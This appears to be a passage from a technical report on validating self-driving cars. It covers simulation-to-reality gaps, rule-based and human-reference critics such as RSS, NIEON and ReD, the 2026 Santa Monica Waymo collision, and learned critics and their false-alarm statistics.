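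Some of the variation arose because a person started the dummy by hand after a countdown, so its timing differed between runs. The researchers therefore put the timings from four track runs into the simulator and repeated each simulation five times. The simulated paths still differed more from the real path than from each other. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not fully reproduce a slight uphill slope.

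Track tests are also slow. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day for about 25 runs. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) proposes a less laborious way to check whether a failure in simulation is caused by artificial sensor data. A program searches real recordings for events that match the simulated one, and engineers then test whether the failure also occurs with the real data. This works only if the fleet has already recorded a similar event.

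### Finding the cause of the difference

A newer experiment replaced parts of the simulation with real equipment to find out which part caused the errors. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a small model car on indoor tracks and tested it in four ways:

- **Simulation only:** both the car and its sensor data are simulated.
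- **Vehicle in the loop:** the real car moves, but its driving software receives simulated sensor data.
- **Mixed reality:** the real car moves and uses its own sensors, and software inserts virtual objects into their data.
- **Real test:** the car, sensors and obstacles are all real.

The experiments used a camera-based end-to-end model and a lidar-based system with separate perception and planning. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane. The table gives the number of failures in the three cases where the results differed.

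| Test | Real | Simulation only | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera model, obstacles on and just after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar system, same track | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera model, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

Simulation alone gave a false alarm in the first case and false confidence in the other two. When the obstacles were in plain view on straight sections of the first track, neither system failed in any set-up. Good agreement between simulated and real driving in easy cases therefore did not predict agreement in harder ones, which is a reason for caution about Waabi's routine examples.

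The simulated car also moved differently from the real one. Its left turns, for example, had a 45% smaller radius. Using the real car with simulated sensors corrected the movement but did not remove the false alarms, which suggests that the sensor data caused them. The researchers confirmed this for the lidar system by giving its planner the true positions of the obstacles. The system then completed all eight runs both in simulation and in reality.

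The experiment is good evidence that a simulator can be wrong in both directions, even for the same driving model. However, the numbers are small, and driving a model car in a room is very different from driving a robotaxi in traffic. The mixed-reality runs also did not match perfectly, since some lane departures happened at slightly different places.

*Cam2Sim* (2026) found a similar effect when it ran one driving system in the real world, in an ordinary simulator and in a simulator with camera views reconstructed from real recordings. The system consistently failed to complete the scenario in the ordinary simulator, but with the reconstructed views it completed every run and followed a path closer to the real one. These results are preliminary, but they support the view that unrealistic images can cause false alarms.

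The physics of the car matters more in extreme manoeuvres. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compared stunt driving in simulation and on a real vehicle. Measures of the path's shape carried over directly, but measures of how fast the car rotated had to be adjusted for speed. The real car reached 5.6 metres per second and the simulated one 12.8, so the comparison is weaker evidence about the higher speeds. Comparing the simulated and real data also revealed a defect that neither showed alone.

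Waabi tests full-size trucks in mixed reality. In *The ultimate driving test for AI* (2025), Urtasun describes a truck that drives on a closed track while an onboard simulator alters its camera and lidar data within milliseconds. The simulator can insert virtual motorcyclists or pedestrians in front of the truck, so a collision with one hurts nobody. The brakes, tyres, computer delays and most of the sensor data are real, but the inserted road users are artificial. By July 2025, Waabi had used the method for more than two years, but Urtasun's post includes no test results. Repeating some of the tests with physical dummies would show whether the truck fails in the same cases.

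## Scoring against rules and a reference human driver

Even an accurate simulation needs a critic to judge the driving. Some critics apply a written standard, such as a traffic rule, a minimum distance or a model of a careful human driver. Engineers can read the standard and trace a failed run to the exact condition it broke, which is much harder with a critic that learned its judgements from data.

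### Turning a traffic rule into a test

Drivers are not supposed to cross a double yellow line. A program can check whether a car has crossed one by comparing the car's outline with the position of the line on a map. But rules can conflict. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (The Wall Street Journal, 2025) gives the example of a car stuck behind a stopped delivery truck. The car shouldn't cross the line, but it shouldn't obstruct traffic either. A human would go round the truck, and Waymo's cars now do the same.

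A critic that allows this exception could apply the following condition at every moment t:

Cross(t) ⇒ Blocked(t) ∧ Clear(t)

Whenever the car is over the line, its own lane must be blocked and the oncoming lane must be clear. Each term needs a definition that a program can check. For example:

- *Cross* means that part of the car is more than 10 centimetres past the line, which allows for small errors in the map.
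- *Blocked* means that a vehicle ahead has stood still for 10 seconds, is not waiting in traffic, and leaves no room to pass within the lane.
- *Clear* means that no oncoming vehicle could reach the car before it is back in its lane.

Suppose passing the truck takes 6 seconds and covers 30 metres. An oncoming car at 13 metres per second covers 78 metres in that time, so it must be at least 108 metres away when the manoeuvre starts. If it is 90 metres away, the run fails, even if the oncoming driver brakes and nobody is hurt.

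Without the exception, the critic would be incomplete because it would fail acceptable driving. Making the exception too broad would make the critic unsound. For instance, if *Blocked* required only a stationary vehicle, the critic would pass a car that overtook a queue at a red light.

### Time to collision and safe distance

Many dangerous moments break no simple traffic rule. One way to find them is to calculate the *time to collision*, which is how long two vehicles would take to touch if neither changed speed or direction:

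time to collision = gap / closing speed

In the motorway cut-in described at the start, the self-driving car was 15 metres behind the other car and travelling 10 metres per second faster, so the time to collision was 1.5 seconds. By the time the self-driving car braked half a second later, it had fallen to 1 second. It fell further to about 0.75 seconds during braking, then rose without limit as the speeds became equal. A critic with a threshold of 1 second would flag the event, although the cars never touched.

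The measure can also miss danger. Two cars travelling one metre apart at 30 metres per second have no closing speed, so their time to collision is infinite. If the one in front brakes, they will almost certainly crash.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) covers this case. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver assistance systems, proposed it in 2017. Its best-known formula gives the smallest safe gap between two cars travelling in the same direction:

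d = v<sub>r</sub>ρ + ½aρ² + (v<sub>r</sub> + aρ)²/(2b) − v<sub>f</sub>²/(2B)

The rear car travels at v<sub>r</sub> and the front car at v<sub>f</sub>. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes at up to B. The rear car takes time ρ to respond, during which it may still accelerate at up to a, and then brakes at b or harder. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before braking, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

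The table uses a response time of 0.5 seconds, with a = 2, b = 6 and B = 8 metres per second squared.

| Situation | Required gap |
|---|---|
| Both cars at 30 metres per second | 39 metres |
| The same, but the rear car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared | 79 metres |
| The same as the first row, but the front car hits an obstacle and stops dead | 95 metres |
| The motorway cut-in, with the front car at 20 metres per second | 70 metres |

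RSS rules out a rear-end collision only if these assumptions hold. If the car in front runs into a stationary lorry, it slows far more sharply than B, so 39 metres would not be enough. Assuming the worst of every driver would solve this, but it would require gaps so long that other drivers would keep moving into them.

The 15-metre gap after the cut-in is far below the required 70 metres. Under RSS, the other driver is responsible for creating that gap, and the self-driving car only has to respond within ρ and brake at b or harder. The self-driving car did both, so it passes under RSS but fails the 1-second threshold. Neither test shows whether an attentive person would have eased off when the other car first drifted towards the line.

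### Waymo's attentive human

A reference driver is meant to answer that question. Waymo's first detailed one was NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on the conflict"), the model of a sober, attentive human from the Chandler follow-up described earlier. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) acknowledges that no real person is always so attentive.

As in Waymo's replays, the model's response time starts when events depart from what the driver expected. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) calls this moment the onset of surprising evidence. People respond quickly to a sudden surprise and more slowly to one that builds up, so a single response time from a laboratory tends to be too long for sudden conflicts and too short for gradual ones.

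Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, express this as a straight line:

response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time is how long the surprising event takes to develop. Waymo fitted the line to data on people who were watching the road when a conflict began. Lowering the line's intercept makes every response faster, much like choosing a quicker group of people as the standard. Waymo uses a lower intercept for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles, which makes the test harder where injuries are more likely. Kusano and colleagues do not give either intercept.

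The motorway cut-in shows how much these choices matter. The figures below are based on an assumed slope of 0.6 and a model human who only brakes, at 6 metres per second squared.

| How the other car cuts in | Intercept | When the model human brakes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suddenly, over 0.5 seconds | 0.4 seconds | 0.7 seconds after the car enters the lane | Collision at 2 metres per second |
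| Suddenly, over 0.5 seconds | 0.3 seconds | 0.6 seconds after the car enters the lane | 0.7 metres to spare |
| After drifting for 1 second | 0.4 seconds | As the car enters the lane | 6.7 metres to spare |

The self-driving car braked after 0.5 seconds and had 1.7 metres to spare. It did better than the model human in both sudden cut-ins, but if the other car had been drifting for a second, the model human would have kept a much larger gap. Changing the intercept by only 0.1 seconds can change whether the model human crashes.

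### Collision Avoidance Testing

Waymo uses NIEON in a programme called Collision Avoidance Testing, which it runs before starting driverless service in a new area. In every scenario, another road user does something surprising and the driver has to respond. The tests for San Francisco and Phoenix in 2022 contained more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them with a pedestrian or cyclist. They worked as follows:

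1. Engineers usually stage the event on a closed track, with dummies where people would be at risk, and build a simulation from the sensor data. They can then change speeds or positions to make the conflict more urgent. If an event is too dangerous or impractical to stage, they simulate all of it.
2. The release under test drives through each scenario.
3. The NIEON model faces the same conflict. It tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and Waymo keeps the best result. A real person would have to choose one without knowing how it would end.
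4. Waymo counts collisions and serious-injury events for both drivers. A collision with a child pedestrian counts as a serious-injury event if the predicted risk of serious injury is at least 1.5%. The threshold is 5% for collisions between vehicles and 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.
5. Waymo compares the totals in 35 groups, defined by the type of conflict and the other road user, and in two broad classes: vehicles, and pedestrians and cyclists. To pass, its driver has to do at least as well as the model on both counts.

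Scoring each group separately stops a good result in one area from hiding a bad one in another. If, compared with the model, the driver had ten fewer collisions with cars running red lights but three more with cyclists, it would have fewer collisions overall but still fail. Kusano and colleagues report that the driver met the standard, but not how many collisions it or the model had in each group.

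A scenario that every driver passes, or that no driver could pass, adds little to the comparison. Waymo therefore varies the model's response time and checks that slower versions fail significantly more often in each group of scenarios. If they don't, it adds scenarios. It does not weight the scenarios by how often they occur on the road, so the results are not a crash rate.

Waymo also checks the simulator by repeating about 70 scenarios on a track with soft dummies. It requires at least as many collisions in simulation as on the track, so that the simulator does not make the driver look safer than it is. These tests provide good evidence about the simulator's reliability in conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, but they don't cover collisions between full-size vehicles, which are too dangerous to stage this way.

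The scenarios' coverage is a weaker point. Waymo reviewed 419 simulated collisions from test drives in which an operator had taken over and another road user had started the conflict. The existing scenarios did not cover 106 of them, or 25%. In 46 of those, a vehicle had left a parking space or driveway in an unfamiliar way. Waymo added scenarios for the missing cases, but the review could reveal only situations that its test cars had already encountered.

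The scoring also does not measure how narrowly the driver avoids a collision. In the gradual cut-in above, the driver and the model human would both get a perfect score, although one had 1.7 metres to spare and the other 6.7. The scoring excludes later collisions in which a vehicle outside the original conflict hits the Waymo car after it has stopped or changed lanes. Estimating that risk would require a model of how those drivers react.

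Even a rise in collisions can be hard to interpret. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new release had more simulated collisions than its predecessor. Waymo's engineers found that the new release braked early and hard, while the old one braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian. They judged the new behaviour more cautious and made no changes, since the release still met the standard. The earlier braking also changed when the NIEON model began to react, so the model's result depends partly on how the self-driving car approaches a conflict.

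### ReD, a reference driver that changes its mind

NIEON mainly predicts when a person would react. Its successor, ReD (Reference Driver), also predicts what the person would do and how they would adjust as the situation develops. Waymo built ReD with Delft University of Technology. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, Nature Communications, 2026) describes the model.

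It is based on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which people act to avoid surprising and unwanted outcomes. ReD repeats the following steps throughout a conflict:

1. It estimates the other vehicle's position and speed from how large the vehicle looks and how fast it appears to grow. Growth below a threshold goes unnoticed, so the model is slow to detect braking far ahead.
2. It updates its *belief*, a set of possible positions and speeds for the other vehicle.
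3. It projects each possibility forward with some random variation. At first it favours futures in which the other driver follows the rules, for example by staying in lane. Once that driver breaks a rule, the model also considers futures in which the violation continues.
4. It checks how well its current plan suits those futures. The worse the plan looks, the faster a running total of surprise grows. When the total reaches a threshold, the model makes a new plan.
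5. It compares a limited number of plans that combine braking, steering and accelerating. It chooses the one with the lowest *expected free energy*, a score that penalises likely collisions, harsh braking or steering, leaving the lane and losing speed. The score also favours plans that would reduce uncertainty, though this made little difference in the tests.

In one example, two cars were travelling at 15 metres per second, 1.5 seconds apart, when the one in front braked hard. ReD took 0.6 seconds to notice and another 0.6 to accumulate enough surprise to respond. Moving a foot from the accelerator to the brake took 0.2 seconds more, so the following car began to slow after 1.4 seconds.

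ReD's choice between braking and swerving follows from the penalties. At low speeds, it usually brakes, because it has little speed to lose and can stop in time. At high speeds, it tends to swerve, often while braking. At 15 metres per second, it swerves more often when the gap is shorter. Earlier studies found broadly similar tendencies in people, but Schumann and colleagues knew of no data detailed enough to test the exact pattern.

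They tested other parts of ReD's behaviour against three sets of human data.

| Conflict | Human data | How ReD compared |
|---|---|---|
| The car ahead brakes hard | Published analyses of response times and braking | Similar response times, and harder braking in more urgent cases |
| An oncoming car enters the lane | 21 or 22 people for each of three versions, in a British driving simulator | Similar manoeuvres and collision rates, but steering at least half a second later in one version |
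| A car turns right into the lane without giving way | 26 people for each of two versions, in a Canadian driving simulator | Typical response times mostly within 0.2 seconds, with slightly fewer collisions in the harder version |

The third test is the strongest evidence, because the researchers had adjusted the model by hand to fit the first two and then left it unchanged for the third. ReD's response times still varied less than people's, probably because it represents one driver rather than a mixed group.

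The oncoming-car scenario also showed how uncertainty can cause a crash. In one version, the car headed almost straight for the participant, who could not tell whether it would keep crossing the lane or turn back. Most people collided with it, and so did ReD in 82% of runs. When the researchers let ReD consider ten times as many plans, its collision rate fell to 52%. When they removed the random variation from its predictions, it avoided every collision but no longer behaved like the human drivers.

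A more realistic human model can therefore be a less demanding standard. A self-driving car that crashed in four out of five such encounters would match the published version of ReD, but few people would consider it a careful driver. NIEON, by contrast, has the advantage of access to the outcomes of all three of its manoeuvres. Anyone who uses ReD as a benchmark has to decide which human limitations to keep.

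According to the preprint *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), four of the seven authors worked for Waymo, and the company funded part of TU Delft's research. Waymo has released the code under a non-commercial licence, so other researchers can check the results and try different assumptions.

The published tests involved only one other vehicle at a time, and it never reacted to what ReD did. Schumann and colleagues say the model would need further visual cues to represent how people notice a pedestrian stepping into the road from the side. It would also need more work to handle several road users hidden from view. The test results are therefore weak evidence about how a person would respond to a child running out from between stopped cars.

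### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published its preliminary findings in March. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger at the school and was travelling at 17 miles per hour with nobody inside. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road, passing between that car and a large SUV in front of it. The Waymo car braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She had minor injuries and did not need to go to hospital.

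Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 miles per hour before the impact. It adds that, according to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour. Waymo presented the difference as evidence that its driver improves safety.

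If both drivers braked at 7 metres per second squared, this difference means that Waymo's driver started only about 0.3 seconds before the model human. At such low speeds, 0.3 seconds of braking makes a large difference to the impact. The comparison is good evidence that the car reacted quickly once the girl was visible.

In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman objects that models such as NIEON leave out the caution a driver should show before a hazard appears. He argues that children running out between cars are a normal part of the school run, so a careful and competent driver would already have slowed down. He told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that such a driver might even have chosen another route. He also pointed out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

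Waymo's speeds allow a rough test of this argument. A car that brakes steadily at a rate b from speed u has a speed v after a distance s, where v² = u² − 2bs. In miles per hour squared, 2bs was 17² − 6² = 253 for the Waymo car and 17² − 14² = 93 for the model human. If each had approached more slowly but started braking where it did, the impact speeds would have been as follows.

| Approach speed | Waymo's driver | Model human |
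|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 11 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops in time | 7 mph |
| 9 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

The calculation assumes that the girl ran out when the car was the same distance away, whatever its speed. It probably understates the benefit of driving slowly, because a slower car covers less ground before it brakes. The girl also came from the car's left and was almost past it when it hit her, so even a short delay might have let her get clear.

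On these figures, a human with ordinary reactions who approached at 9 miles per hour would have stopped in time, whereas Waymo's driver, which reacts faster but approached at 17, did not. Koopman's objection is therefore strong if a careful person would have driven at 9. The 14-mile-per-hour figure does not show whether they would have, because it appears to be calculated for a human approaching at the same speed as the Waymo car, an assumption Scanlon and colleagues also made in their Chandler study.

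The speed limit is also inconclusive. College Towns' *Waymo Hits a Kid Walking to School* says the car was speeding, because the limit outside the school is 15 miles per hour when children are present. The NTSB places the collision about 40 feet beyond that zone, where the limit was 25. The car might have broken the lower limit moments earlier, but it could also have left the zone at 15 and accelerated gently to 17. A critic that checked only the speed limit at the point of impact would have found no violation.

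Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, partly to show what the girl was doing before she emerged. If the car's cameras picked her up as she got out, the conflict arguably began earlier than Waymo assumed in its comparison. NHTSA has opened an investigation and, according to its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), will examine whether the car drove with appropriate caution, given the time of day and the children nearby. By September 2026, NTSB had not determined the probable cause.

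Waymo's driver can be cautious in advance. In the Chandler reconstructions, it prevented more than half of the avoidable collisions without an urgent manoeuvre, for instance by slowing to let another vehicle turn. The comparison with NIEON left out those cases because they never became urgent. Waymo says that ReD can also represent a person who anticipates danger, which would address part of Koopman's objection. However, the human data in the 2026 study all came from emergencies.

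### Choosing the standard

Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* contrasts a driver who is always attentive with Koopman's careful and competent driver, who also adjusts to the surroundings. In Santa Monica, the Waymo car did better than the attentive driver but may have done worse than the careful and competent one. Better simulation alone will not settle which comparison should count, because that is partly a judgement about how much caution the public can expect. The choice of comparison also affects the minimum scores a developer sets for release.

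A written standard lets outsiders have this argument. Koopman could identify what Waymo's comparison left out because the company had published how NIEON works. Anyone can propose a stricter test, such as a limit of 10 miles per hour when passing queues of cars outside a school at drop-off time. A program could easily check this limit, but someone would still have to define a queue, choose the hours and decide whether the same limit should apply outside a playground.

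Such a rule would also not cover harm that nobody had thought to describe. Collision Avoidance Testing, for example, scores whether there is a collision and how severe the impact is, but not what the car does next. In Santa Monica the car stopped almost immediately, and a remote worker called the emergency services before directing it to the kerb, but a car that drove on with someone trapped underneath could get the same score.

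## Scoring with learned models and human raters

Written rules usually apply the same way in every situation, so they can penalise sensible driving and reward bad driving. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) demonstrated this in the CARLA simulator with a corridor between two parked cars, narrowed until a car could not fit through and the right response was to stop. CARLA's usual score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and other infractions. When the corridor was too narrow, a driving model that hit the parked cars in all 12 runs averaged 52.2 points, while three drivers that always stopped averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. The score does not always favour collisions, since another model that hit the cars every time averaged 36.1.

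A person would see at once that the car should stop, but there is too much driving for people to watch. Waymo's cars cover more than 4 million miles a week. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is 160,000 hours of driving, which would take 4,000 people working full time to watch. Developers therefore train models to imitate human judgement, and people review the cases that the models pick out.

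### What Waymo has disclosed about its critic

Waymo says that its critic, which checks road and simulated driving for safety, legality and comfort, lets its engineers concentrate on the most complex cases. The company also says that the critic, combined with Waymo's calibrated driving data, can precisely measure driving quality in any scenario.

Waymo's posts about the critic include no figures to support that claim, such as the share of bad driving the critic catches, how often it flags good driving, or how often engineers disagree with it. The posts also do not specify whose judgements the critic learned from.

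A Waymo dataset offers a rough comparison. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) used written criteria and a multimodal language model to search 6.4 million miles of logs for rare situations. The search selected 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of that material. The 30% is not an estimate of the critic's accuracy, because the search looked for unusual situations rather than bad driving. The reviewers also could not find rare situations in the miles the search had left out.

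### Scores from human raters

The same dataset includes human ratings of possible responses to each situation. Raters first find the earliest moment when the problem is visible. A model then proposes up to 64 paths for the next 5 seconds, and software and raters narrow these down to three, at least one of which must be good. Each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for being unsafe, unlawful or late to react, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. Raters can deduct more if a path has several faults.

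The Rater Feedback Score compares a driver's planned path with the three rated ones after 3 and 5 seconds. Each rated path has a zone around it. At 11 metres per second or more, the zone after 3 seconds extends 4 metres forwards and backwards and 1 metre to each side. A plan inside the zone gets the rated path's score, r. Outside it, the score falls quickly:

score = r × 0.1<sup>d − 1</sup>

Here d is the plan's distance from the rated path divided by the zone's limit, in whichever direction gives the larger result. A plan that is 1.5 metres to the side of a 10-point path after 3 seconds gets 10 × 0.1<sup>0.5</sup>, or 3.2 points. If it is back inside the zone after 5 seconds, it gets 10 points for that moment and averages 6.6.

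The scoring program raises any result below 4 to 4, so a plan to turn right gets 4 points even if all three rated paths turn left. A good plan that the raters never considered also gets 4, as does one that matches a path rated 2. A low score therefore cannot be used to tell dangerous plans from unexpected ones. The deductions are also surprisingly mild. Under the written scheme, a path with a single safety fault could keep 8 points, more than the 6 that Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for a safe path.

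This open-loop test needs new human ratings for every new scene, whereas a learned judge can score scenes that nobody has rated.

### DriveCritic

Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DriveCritic*, trained a vision-language model to choose the better of two paths. They wanted to correct mistakes made by EPDMS, a rule-based score from the NAVSIM benchmark:

EPDMS = (product of penalty scores) × (weighted average of quality scores)

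The penalty scores cover collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction and traffic lights. A zero for any of these makes the total zero. The quality scores cover time to collision, progress, lane keeping and comfort.

Song and colleagues found that trained human drivers averaged only 0.87 for both progress and lane keeping on the benchmark's test recordings. The lane-keeping score drops to zero if the car is more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for over 2 seconds, even if it has moved over to give a stopped vehicle more room. The progress score compares the distance covered with that of a reference planner, so slowing down for a good reason can also lower it.

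The researchers built 5,730 pairs, each with the human driver's path and an alternative from a fixed library. In 3,289 pairs, one path kept to the lane better and the other made more progress. In the other 2,441, the alternative differed mainly by making more progress.

The lead author alone labelled the 1,166 test pairs and discarded unclear cases. The 4,564 training pairs had no individual human labels. For the lane-keeping pairs, the researchers assumed that the human driver's path was better, as it had been in 92% of the equivalent test pairs. OpenAI's GPT-5 labelled the progress pairs; its labels had matched the lead author's on 82% of the equivalent test pairs.

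The model, Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters, received camera images, an overhead map showing both paths, the car's speed and acceleration, and the two disputed scores. It first learned from 1,100 explanations that GPT-5 wrote after being given the answers. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for choosing the labelled path and using the required format. Training on the explanations alone raised accuracy to 64.5%, while reinforcement learning alone gave only 46.4%.

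| Method | Agreement with the annotator |
|---|---|
| EPDMS | 41.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL before training | 48.0% |
| OpenAI o3 | 53.3% |
| GPT-5 | 55.2% |
| Image classifier trained on the same pairs | 64.8% |
| DriveCritic | 76.0% |

EPDMS did worse than chance partly because the researchers had looked for cases in which it was likely to be wrong. DriveCritic's result is also less impressive than it seems, because the annotator preferred the human driver's path in 912 of the 1,166 pairs, so always choosing that path would have given 78% agreement. DriveCritic's input did not identify the human path, but most of its training labels simply assumed that path was better. It may therefore have partly learned to recognise recorded paths instead of good driving.

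When the researchers swapped the order of the two paths, DriveCritic changed its choice in 18% of pairs, so it was right in both orders for only about 67%. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure agreement between annotators, and that the model does not take into account changes in the scene over time, such as a traffic light turning red.

### Judges that choose which rules apply

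Vision-language models are poor at judging exact distances, so *DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA study, leaves the measurements to ordinary code. The model selects which of seven rules are relevant to the scene. If the car has to cross a line to get round a stopped truck, for example, the model can switch off the lane-keeping rule but leave the collision rule on.

Annotators judged whether the driving was reasonable in 33,577 two-second clips in which human drivers had scored badly on the rules, and considered 15% of the clips failures. The test set had 1,083 clips, 23% of them failures. DriveJudge scored a reasonable clip above a failure about 79% of the time, compared with 58% for EPDMS. At its best threshold, DriveJudge classified 84% of clips correctly, but approving every clip would have been right 77% of the time.

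DriveJudge can discount a broken rule, but it cannot detect a fault that none of its seven rules measures. The rules do not cover traffic lights, although the annotators' examples of unreasonable driving include a car running a red light. Sun and colleagues calculated that even a perfect choice of rules would match the annotators on only 93.8% of clips. If all the disagreements were missed failures, they would make up about 40% of the failures in the dataset.

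Sun and colleagues also used DriveCritic's test pairs, after removing 304 that they considered ambiguous. DriveJudge agreed with the annotator on 82.8% of the remaining 862 pairs, against 76.3% for DriveCritic. However, the annotator must have preferred the human path in all 304 removed pairs. The annotator had originally preferred it in 912 pairs, and only 608 of those remained after the removals. The 608 follows from the result for a score based on distance from the human path, which always favors that path and was right for 70.5% of the remaining pairs.

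The annotator also preferred the slower human path in exactly 304 of the progress pairs. If these are the pairs that Sun and colleagues removed, the slower path is never the right answer in the remaining progress pairs, and a judge that always favoured the faster path would get them all right.

### Critics that also steer the car

Some learned critics help decide what the car does. In *DriveReward*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score proposed paths so that a driver can choose the best one or learn from the scores. The model's accuracy was 80.6% on whether a path would lead to a collision and 97.6% on whether it was lawful. A larger vision-language model produced the lawfulness labels, so the second figure measures agreement with that model, not with people or traffic law.

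*Judge, Then Drive* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as both driver and critic. The model proposes a path, lists the risks and then produces a corrected path. It successfully completed 73.3% of the closed-loop Bench2Drive routes, compared with 67.3% for the best earlier systems in the study.

A critic that chooses or corrects the path has to be evaluated as part of the driver, as does Waymo's onboard validation layer. Better driving is evidence that the critic's corrections help, but not that it can recognise the faults that remain, so a separate critic still has to look for those.

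### False alarms among rare violations

Test sets such as DriveJudge's contain many failures, but violations are rare in real driving. Suppose a fleet commits 10 violations in a million miles, and a critic catches 90% of them but raises one false alarm per 1,000 miles. The critic would produce 9 true flags and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

A critic that is stricter about what it flags produces fewer false alarms but misses more violations. The following invented settings show this trade-off over the same million miles.

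| Share of violations caught | False-alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Flags to review per true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 per 100 miles | 9.9 | 10,000 | 1,011 |
| 90% | 1 per 1,000 miles | 9 | 1,000 | 112 |
| 60% | 1 per 10,000 miles | 6 | 100 | 18 |

Even the middle setting would be useful on the road. At 4 million miles a week, the critic would raise about 4,000 flags. If each took 5 minutes to review, eight or nine people could check them all, while watching all the driving would take 4,000 people. But 10 billion simulated miles would produce 10 million false alarms, too many for people to check.

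A short test cannot establish such a low false-alarm rate. *LSRE* (2025) tested a learned risk detector on 30 minutes of normal driving in CARLA, which would cover only 15 miles at 30 miles per hour. The detector wrongly reported danger in 8.29% of frames, or 0.98% with brief fluctuations filtered out.

### Correcting the flag rate

If people cannot check every flag, evaluators can estimate the true violation rate from the critic's known errors. Suppose they divide the driving into one-mile stretches. Let θ be the share that contain a violation, s the share of those that the critic flags, and f the share of the other stretches that it flags by mistake. The total share flagged, p, is then:

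p = sθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the corrected rate:

θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction, which dates from 1978, to language models that grade other models' answers. In the example, p is 1,009 per million, f is 1,000 per million and s is 0.9, so the formula gives 9/0.899, or about 10 violations per million miles, which is the correct rate.

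The estimate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, f. If evaluators put f at 990 per million instead of 1,000, the estimate rises to 21 violations. If they put it at 1,020, the estimate falls below zero. The number of flags in a million miles could also easily vary by 60 in either direction by chance, far more than the 9 true flags. To measure f with a standard error of 1%, reviewers would need to count about 10,000 false alarms, which would take 10 million miles.

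Lee and colleagues estimate s and f from a sample that both people and the judge have labelled. In one of their examples, about 200 labelled answers were enough to estimate a model's accuracy to within about 5 percentage points. But a random sample of 200 miles would almost certainly contain no violations, so it could not be used to estimate s.

If people check every flag, false alarms no longer affect the estimate. Evaluators can then divide the number of confirmed violations by the share the critic catches, which gives 9/0.9 = 10. The estimate still depends on the critic's miss rate, which may differ between releases.

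Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar problem when a judge graded two language models' answers to biology questions. The difference s − f was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. Using the same error rates for both could produce a confident comparison that favoured the wrong model.

The same could happen with two releases of a driver. Suppose the old release commits 10 violations and the critic detects 9. The new release commits 12 violations of an unfamiliar kind, and the critic detects only 6. If evaluators still assume that the critic detects 90%, they estimate 6.7 violations for the new release and wrongly conclude that it is safer.

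### Why the miss rate is hard to know

Reviewers can measure false alarms by checking the events the critic flags, but to find missed violations they have to watch driving it didn't flag. In the example, the critic misses one violation per million miles. Reviewers would need to watch about 3 million unflagged miles to have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss. At 25 miles per hour, that is 120,000 hours of driving.

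To measure how often the critic misses failures, evaluators need failures that were found without it, such as through crash reports, rider complaints or faults staged in simulation. Staged faults are useful because the right answer is known, but they test the critic only on faults somebody thought to stage.

Suppose riders report 20 confirmed violations and the critic had already flagged 18 of them. The measured catch rate is 90%, but with so few cases the 95% interval runs from 68% to 99%. That interval applies to all violations only if the reported ones are typical, and they may not be, because riders are likely to notice when the car brakes hard or runs a red light but less likely to notice when it passes too close to a cyclist.

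If the critic tends to miss the same violations that riders miss, rider reports will overstate how many it catches. For example, suppose half of all violations are obvious and half are subtle, and the critic catches 90% of the obvious ones but only 10% of the subtle ones. If riders report only obvious violations, the measured catch rate will be about 90%, although the critic catches only half of all violations.

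## When the three roles share a model or a training loop

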